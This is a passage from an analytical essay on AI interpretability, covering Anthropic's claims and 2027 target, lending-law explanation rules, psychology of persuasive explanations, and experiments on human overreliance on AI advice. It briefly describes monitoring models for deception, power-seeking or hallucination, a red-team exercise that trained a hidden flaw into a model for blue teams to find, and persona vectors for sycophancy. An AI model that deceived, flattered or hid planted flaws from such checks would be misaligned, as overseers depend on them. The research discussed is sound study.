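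Others replied that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much work remained. Chris Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges lay ahead, even if "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". One participant thought the firm was simply lying to governments, not misled by hype.

Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet came half a year after the letter, so they can't have misled the people who drafted it. An earlier Anthropic paper on autoencoders appeared in October 2023, a few weeks before the letter, but it covered only a toy model with a single layer. Someone who knew only of the excitement about that paper might have concluded that the problem was close to a solution, which is still far from "resolved". Since the sentence cites no research, outsiders cannot tell whether its drafters were misled, careless or dishonest. Carmack's explanation suggests that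 he, at least, was careless.

It is just as hard to show that the sentence influenced anyone. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report in February. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found that the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety, and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. Both findings suited the firm, but the case for them concerned competition and the UK's economic position, and did not require models to be transparent. Nobody appears to have traced either finding to the firm's evidence.

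In July 2024, the US Commerce Department recommended against restricting open models for the time being because the evidence about their risks was insufficient. It proposed to keep monitoring them. This reasoning suggests that the department did not believe the black-box problem was solved, since that belief would have given it a much simpler argument against restrictions.

### Amodei's target

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gave policymakers nearly the opposite of the firm's account. He wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

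Amodei was still optimistic. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up likely to catch a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic's separate goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought the work was urgent because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such AI in total ignorance of how it works.

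Amodei wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed mandating the tests themselves, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He also asked for export controls on chips to China, arguing that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems.

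Amodei deserves credit for his candour, but he had a stake in the argument. He had supported export controls for years on other grounds, and he says openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that particularly value explanations of decisions.

Governments have since moved partway toward what Amodei wanted. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House accepted that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, and proposed an interpretability research programme under the defence research agency DARPA. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It is unknown whether the essay influenced either step. A California task force had already suggested some of the same ideas, as he mentions, and many researchers had been telling governments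 for years that models are opaque.

With 2027 less than a month away, there is no public sign that Anthropic has met its target. In June 2026 its interpretability team wrote that studying transcripts through autoencoder features "continues to be unwieldy". An autoencoder analyses one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. The team had tried workarounds, such as using contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant features of Claude Opus 4.6, and was experimenting with autoencoders that average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation. The team is making serious use of these tools, but the difficulties it describes suggest that it doesn't yet have a reliable scan.

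The target is also hard to assess because, without a complete list of a model's problems, nobody can tell whether a tool detects most of them. Amodei describes one way to get a partial answer. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and several "blue teams" then tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Because the red team knows what the flaw is, repeating the experiment with many flaws would give a detection rate. That rate might not apply to accidental flaws, which could be subtler than anything a red team thinks of.

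### What the law counts as an explanation

The essay also contains a claim about the law. In some applications, Amodei wrote, the fact that nobody can see inside a model is "literally a legal blocker", and his example is mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain decisions. The main rules on explanation in lending are these:

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it must contain | When it applies |
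|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B (adverse-action notices) | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | Now |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 of the GDPR | A person subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The bank that uses a high-risk system | Enough information to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
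| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom the decision seriously affects | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Originally 2 August 2026, but see below |

The American rule is the narrowest. A lender that refuses the applicant from the earlier example cannot just tell her that she fell short of the qualifying score. It must give specific reasons based on factors its system scored. But under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. Of the four things she might mean by "why", she gets a brief answer only to the first, which inputs mattered.

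The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists for the same refusal, and both are lawful.

None of this requires the lender to know what happens inside the network. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, stated in 2022 that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse, so a lender that has no accurate way of finding the principal reasons should not be using the model. Amodei is right to that extent. But a lender that finds them by varying the entries on the form and watching the score has met the requirement without tracing any circuits. Internal findings could still expose a mistake in the letter. Suppose the network lowers the score for changes of address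 only when the applicant has certain occupations. A letter that lists only her addresses would then be misleading, and an analyst who had found the internal pattern for insecure work would know to test the two entries together.

European law goes further, but it helps interpretability researchers less than they might expect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

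A complete trace of the network would therefore fail as an explanation to the customer, even if it were faithful. The Court's suggested alternative does not require access to the network's internals. The bank can change the number of moves in the application from three to one, run the application again and report the new score.

The words "actually applied" give evidence from inside a model a possible role. If a company offers a tidy account of its procedure and an expert can show that the network does something else, the account is false and the company has not complied. A regulator or judge would assess that evidence. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. No court appears to have decided such a case based on interpretability findings.

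The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Those duties include Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so lawyers could dispute whether an applicant can use it before December 2027.

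Article 13 is mainly about whether a system is fit for its intended use. The company that supplies the scoring system must tell the bank what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to go wrong. Where appropriate, it must also describe the training data, which bears on the third sense of "why", though the applicant may never see that description. The supplier must also explain, but only "where applicable", how the system can help explain its outputs. The rest of the information may help a loan officer more than explanations of individual outputs, whose effects researchers have tested on clinicians, among others.

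Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the bank what part the system played in its decision. The true answer might be that the score determined the outcome, or that an officer reviewed the file and could have overruled the score. Studying the network's activations would not reveal which is true, because the answer depends on how the bank used the score. The "main elements of the decision" will usually be the inputs that mattered most.

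The explanation helps the applicant decide whether she has grounds to challenge the refusal. Other laws, on discrimination and data protection, then set the standard for whether it was justified.

### A bank that looks inside its models

Banks also want interpretability for reasons beyond their obligations to customers. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast released by the trade publication Risk.net on 23 October, present two quantitative analysts at Barclays who have developed a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The pair had argued for the approach in a 2025 paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, which they believed was the first to apply such methods to language models in finance. The paper describes experiments on trading strategies, sentiment analysis, bias and the detection of hallucinations, which are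 false statements that a model presents as fact. The analysts also argued that the methods could help banks meet regulators' demands for interpretability.

Monitoring is easier to justify because a monitor can be useful without explaining anything. If a pattern of activations tends to appear when a model invents a figure, a bank can hold back the answer for a person to check, even if no one fully understands the pattern. To judge the method, an outsider would want to know how many bad answers it catches, how often it stops good ones, and whether it outperforms a cheaper monitor that reads only the model's text.

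The regulatory argument needs more support. Lending rules show that a regulator may want the principal reasons for a refusal, or an explanation of the procedure that is clear enough for a customer to follow. A list of active features provides neither, though it could serve as evidence for either one if the bank had confirmed by testing that the features affect the output.

Barclays is the kind of customer Amodei had in mind, a company in a heavily regulated industry with a reason to pay for explanations. But there seems to be no public evidence that the bank has approved, rejected or changed a model because of what the method found, or that anyone there relies on a model differently as a result. A bank that caught a faulty model this way might well keep that private, so the method could be having more effect than outsiders can see.

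## Why does a description of a system's insides persuade people?

Few people who hear an interpretability claim can check it. A journalist, a member of parliament or a loan officer cannot inspect the network, so they have to judge the description by how convincing it sounds. For decades, psychologists have studied what makes an explanation feel convincing, and some of the factors they have found have little to do with whether the explanation is good. But most of their experiments concern household devices and brain scans, and some well-known results looked weaker when other researchers repeated the experiments.

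### Thinking that one understands

People tend to believe they know how familiar things work until somebody asks them to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

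One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works inside. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) showed 329 students photographs of 41 devices and asked them to rate how well they understood how each one works. About half of the students saw whole devices, and the rest saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and the whole version scored higher for 40 of the 41 devices. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day could similarly mistake skill at getting answers for knowledge of how the model produces them.

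In this result, a look inside made people more modest, so it does not always make them overconfident. But the photographs showed parts without explaining them, whereas a story about interpretability usually says that scientists have already explained what they found. Zemla and Corral cite an earlier experiment in which people believed they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it. In another, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane felt more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". A reader who learns how Claude chose the rhyme for a couplet has learned something real, but may also gain unearned confidence that they understand how Claude answers medical questions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the illusion could grow when people assume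 that a source knows more than it does, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

Asking people to explain something lowers their confidence, but perhaps not just because the attempt exposes gaps in their knowledge of that subject, as psychologists long assumed. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also said they knew less about how snow forms. A bank might therefore lower a loan officer's confidence by asking her to explain how the network turned three changes of address into a refusal. But she might also become less sure of things she does know, such as how often the network's past scores were right.

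### Reasons with nothing in them

People can also be persuaded by a statement that has the form of an explanation but tells them nothing new. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier if she could go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) gives the results for a request to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% of people agreed, and when she said she was in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when she said she had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When she asked for a larger favour, to copy twenty pages, this empty reason worked no better than giving none.

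Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect in software. They made a mock-up of a nutrition app and gave it to 30 people with a background in IT, in three groups of ten. Everyone had to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app always recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones describing what the app calculated and how certain it was, and the third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

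Participants who saw empty explanations felt they understood the app's processing about as well as those who saw real ones (a median of 4 out of 5 in both groups, against 3 with no explanation). Median trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. Four people in each of the two explanation groups chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

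With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described the answers but did not test them statistically. The four participants who chose the salad may also have responded to a promise in the empty explanation rather than to the appearance of a reason. It told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and these four said they wanted the best result for the mother.

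Names can have a similar appeal. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that included an empty label for the phenomenon, and other studies in which they preferred longer explanations or ones with more causes. Feature names, such as "insecure work" in the bank's network, could make an explanation more appealing in the same way.

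However, AI users do not accept every explanation they get. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier that explained its decisions. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) tested explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants saw an AI's prediction and judged whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none, and most leaned towards their own intuition.

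Placebo explanations therefore seem to work in some settings and backfire in others, perhaps depending on how much people already know about the task. Comparing an explanation only with no explanation doesn't show how much of its effect comes from the content. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that receives an empty explanation, like the sugar pill in a drug trial.

### Brain scans and smaller parts

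The best-known experiments on descriptions of a system's insides concern the human brain. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings to rate. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each explanation added that brain scans had traced the effect to frontal lobe circuitry, which doesn't help explain why people make the error.

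*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes Weisberg's research, in which 81 novices, 22 students of cognitive neuroscience and 48 neuroscience experts rated good and bad explanations, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

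The brain might have special prestige, or people might simply like explanations that refer to smaller parts. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested the second idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, using findings from six fields, from physics to social science. One item concerned why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the males are territorial and head-bobbing is a sign of aggression. The reductive version added that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone, which did not help explain the head-bobbing. The researchers kept all versions within four words of each other in length so that nobody could prefer one merely for being longer.

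The 259 participants gave reductive explanations, which included extra lower-level detail, an average rating of 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, against 1.04 for the others. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so the quality of an explanation mattered several times as much as the extra detail. Among the online workers in the sample, the detail raised the average rating of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. In social science, where the detail came from psychology, it lowered the ratings. Of the individual fields, only psychology showed a statistically significant effect, though four others came close.

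### What survived replication

The evidence for persuasion is weakest for brain images. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image makes the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried and failed to build on this result, then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original study's, the image had little or no effect. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature. They also observed that a brain image can carry information, so people who find it persuasive are not necessarily being misled by its appearance. According to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, another group found that brain images added nothing to explanations that already contained irrelevant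 neuroscience in words.

The effect of the words has held up better. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who reads the version with neuroscience rates it higher than about 60% of people rate the version without it, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect.

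The effect varies a lot around that average. Bennett and McLaughlin's prediction interval, the range where they would expect the true effect in a new experiment to fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.72, so some forms of neuroscience may make explanations less appealing. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true average could be smaller. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger when people could compare versions with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they judged how convincing an argument was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. In a summary for general readers, Bennett and McLaughlin say that neuroscience information does not lead to objective changes in understanding.

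Väth and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment in a preregistered online study with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise and lowered them among the most expert. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Ratings also varied about as much between the psychological findings as between good and bad explanations. In a separate exercise, which used only the curse-of-knowledge item, 887 biology and biochemistry students gave the good explanation 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. An experimenter who used only that item would have concluded that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations less convincing.

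The general preference for smaller parts is in more doubt. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with materials similar or identical to those of Hopkins and colleagues. They could not reproduce the effect, and suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought or may be changing over time. An earlier student replication, which FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records, also failed. It is weaker evidence because it also did not detect a significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was very strong in the original.

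### From brains to artificial networks

All of these experiments concern human psychology or the natural world, so applying them to news about AI is an inference. Suppose the bank could send its refused applicant any of four letters:

| | Gives a reason | Restates the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No internal detail | You have moved three times in five years, and our past borrowers who moved often were more likely to default. | We refused your application because it did not reach the standard we require. |
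| With internal detail | The same, plus: When the network read your form, a group of neurons in its later layers became active. | The same, plus: When the network read your form, a group of neurons in its later layers became active. |

She learns nothing useful from the sentence about neurons, since some neurons become active whatever she writes. If the neuroscience results carry over, she would still find a letter with that sentence more satisfying than one without it. Researchers could test this cheaply and use the same design with news stories instead of letters.

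It is reasonable to expect descriptions of a model's insides to persuade people somewhat, because artificial neurons stand in roughly the same relation to a chatbot's answers as brain cells do to a person's behaviour, and journalists describe both in the same vocabulary. Few readers have the expertise that made neuroscientists resistant. But the effect is modest even for brains, and a real finding about a model's neurons is often relevant to the behaviour it accompanies. In the "rabbit" experiment, switching the feature off did change the line, so someone who finds it persuasive isn't making the mistake that Weisberg's novices made.

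People also already have opinions about AI. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave participants a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Those who liked the outcome judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive, while those whose beliefs it contradicted rated the same study poorly. An investor in AI and a critic of it might likewise judge the same report about Goodfire's neurons by whether it fits their views, and more detail about the method might not bring them closer to agreement.

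If the results for images also apply to AI, the picture of a glowing network often printed beside a story persuades readers less than one sentence about what the network's neurons did.

### Showing people a chatbot's activations

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, comes closest to testing any of this with a real model. It introduces a tool that predicts a chatbot's behavior from the model's activations and shows the prediction to people without technical training.

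The researchers began with eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter people and agree with them). For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. A second, small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answered 40 questions under every instruction, which gave 400 answers per trait. The researchers averaged the small model's activations over the answers that showed the trait, then subtracted the average over those that showed the opposite. The result is a direction in the model's activations, which they call a persona vector.

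A user of the tool writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character. The tool takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, *a*, and compares them with the persona vector, *b*, to get a persona score:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The dot product a · b is calculated the same way as a feature's strength, with the persona vector as the weights. Dividing it by ‖b‖, the length of the persona vector, measures how far the prompt's activations extend in the trait's direction. The researchers rescaled the scores against the most extreme prompts they could generate and showed them in a circular diagram, where a longer wedge means a stronger trait.

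They checked the scores on prompts that a language model had written to call for each trait at five strengths. For five traits, including empathy and toxicity, the intended strength accounted for 73–90% of the variation in the scores. For sycophancy it was a little over half, and for hallucination only 34%. The check shows how well a score reflects the strength intended in the prompt, but the chatbot might still behave differently once a conversation starts.

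Eighty American adults then each designed a chatbot to give emotional support. After writing a prompt, they predicted how strongly it would bring out each trait and rated how much they trusted the model. Forty-two then saw the diagram, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted with their own bot for up to ten minutes, could revise the prompt, and answered a second questionnaire.

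Participants' predictions differed significantly from the persona scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The count of 15 treats each trait and its opposite separately and leaves out "toxic", which never registered. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

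That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows, because it treats the persona scores as the truth about the chatbot. A participant's honesty rating of 8 out of 10 may be consistent with a tool's score of 0.4 of the most extreme prompt's score, since nothing ties the two scales together. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made people look worse calibrated than they are. Participants' predictions rose and fell with the scores on all fifteen traits, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. To show that people misjudge their chatbots, the researchers would need to compare the predictions with what the bots said in conversation.

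The diagram had no measurable effect on what people built. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the final chatbots had similar scores. It also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet those who saw it rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to see it again at 6.05.

### Did the diagram raise trust?

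The abstract of *Neural Transparency* states that the interface "significantly increased user trust". After the chat, people who had seen the diagram rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = .042). But the researchers had also measured trust before anyone saw the diagram, and the change from the first rating to the second did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437).

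Both results can be true because the people who would later see the diagram already reported somewhat more trust than the other group. Karny and colleagues treat the groups as equivalent because this initial gap was not statistically significant (p = .193). But in a sample of 80, a gap too small to be significant can still account for much of the final difference. The test statistics they report imply an initial gap of about 0.29 standard deviations and a final gap of 0.46, so more than half of the final gap may have existed before the diagram appeared.

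To say that the diagram increased trust is to make a claim about change, and the direct test of change does not support it. The trust result was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to fall below .05. If the diagram had no effect on anything and the ten comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one such result. (They are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

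The diagram may still have affected trust. With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily miss a moderate effect, and the extra rise in trust was in the predicted direction. A larger study that compared final trust after adjusting for initial trust would be a better test. It should also include the placebo group that Eiband and colleagues recommend, which could see an equally attractive diagram with scores from somebody else's prompt. If trust rose as much with the wrong scores, the information from the activations would not be the cause.

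Even a real increase in trust would not establish overtrust, because nobody measured how much trust the chatbots deserved. One participant reported asking for truth and honesty, seeing from the tool's diagram that the model wasn't prioritizing them, and then receiving false information from the bot. If the tool reliably gave such warnings, it would lower trust in the chatbots that deserve less of it, and an average across all users could hide that benefit.

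An earlier dashboard, TalkTuner, showed users what a chatbot's activations suggested it had inferred about them, such as their age or level of education. Unlike the diagram, it also let users make a small intervention by changing those inferences. According to Karny and colleagues, it improved transparency and the user's experience.

### Explanation or accuracy

In seven studies of public attitudes to AI, published in 2022, Nussberger and colleagues found that participants valued interpretability across many uses, and thought it more important when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when participants had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they put accuracy first, especially in those same situations.

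Surveys of this kind tell participants how accurate each system is, which people seldom know in practice. The loan officer can read an explanation as soon as the network produces a score. She may wait years to learn whether an applicant she approved has repaid, and she will probably never learn whether the woman she refused would have. Even if she cares most about accuracy, she may have only the explanation to judge it by.

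## Do explanations lead people to follow wrong outputs, and what reduces it?

An explanation may make a loan officer more likely to follow a model's score if the officer has little else to judge it by. Following the score helps the bank when it is sound but harms the bank when it is wrong. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow a model's answer whether or not it was right. In others, explanations made no measurable difference, and in a few they helped people reject wrong answers, mainly when the explanation made the answer easy to check.

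### Measuring reliance

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and makes the final decision. They do this first without explanations, then with explanations on a similar set of questions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
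| Overreliance | 80% | 95% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |

The overreliance rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the person follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of its correct answers that she rejects. With only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong one. Without explanations, she accepts 76 correct answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, and with explanations she accepts 79 and rejects 1. She gets 80 decisions right in both cases, although with explanations she accepts nearly all of the model's answers.

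If the model is right with probability p, and the person follows a share c of its correct answers and w of its wrong ones, her accuracy is

A = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

When p is 0.8, a rise of one percentage point in c offsets a rise of four points in w. In the example, c rises by 3.75 points and w by 15, so the two effects cancel. The difference c − w, which measures how well she tells good advice from bad, falls from 15 points to 3.75.

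Accuracy can also rise without any better understanding. Someone who gets 65 of these questions right on her own would get 80 by copying the model. An explanation that only made her follow the model more often would therefore look like a success in any study that reported only accuracy.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance more carefully. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Agreement with the model is a poor measure of this because a person may have reached the same answer independently. Most of the studies therefore asked people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. When the answer is a number, researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

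weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

### A model with nothing hidden

If explanations help people catch errors, they should help most when a model is simple enough to read in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. About 1,000 of them saw predictions from a formula that adds or subtracts dollar amounts for features such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and some of these people also saw the formula itself. The formula used either two features or eight, but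 both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output for a new apartment, so they had understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-feature version as a black box followed theirs, even though following it closely would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the last apartment in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

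The second experiment gave the same result with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median. In the first, people who could see the two-feature formula rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they did not follow them more. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

Few explanations could be as faithful as the visible formula, because the formula was the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal. Despite its faithfulness, the formula did not help users catch mistakes.

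Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. People who were busy with the formula may not have noticed that three bathrooms is unusual for a one-bedroom apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing this out, and the gap between those who could see the formula and those who couldn't nearly disappeared. The note drew attention to the case in which the model was likely to fail, without explaining how the model worked.

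### Following right and wrong answers alike

By 2020, many studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone had been more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made those people defer to the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

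Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. Explanations were highlighted text for reviews and a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared for logic questions. Workers on the review tasks earned an extra bonus only above 90% accuracy, so they couldn't get it by copying the AI.

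On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Those who also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

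Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people shown an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people shown only a confidence score. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and became warier.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how often people give up their own answer for an AI's. They showed 283 people the records of Portuguese university students and asked which students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some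 extent.

Those rates combine four groups, one of which saw no explanations, so they don't isolate the effect of explanations. Comparing the groups is more informative, though Spillner and colleagues describe that comparison as exploratory. The other three groups saw how much each item in the student's record had mattered, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but barely helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%.

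Spillner and colleagues ran the text and bar-chart groups in a second round, with a different system producing the suggestions. Because both the format and the system changed, the prose may not be to blame.

Participants also paid little attention to the explanations. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own view. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, but they would have scored 73.3% by copying its answer every time.

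### Professionals and misleading explanations

Data scientists make similar mistakes, even though their job includes finding faults in models before anyone else relies on them. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two common explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. Many overtrusted or misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

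In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map explanation. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not measurably increase the harm from the biased models, but they also did not measurably reduce it, as people often expect them to.

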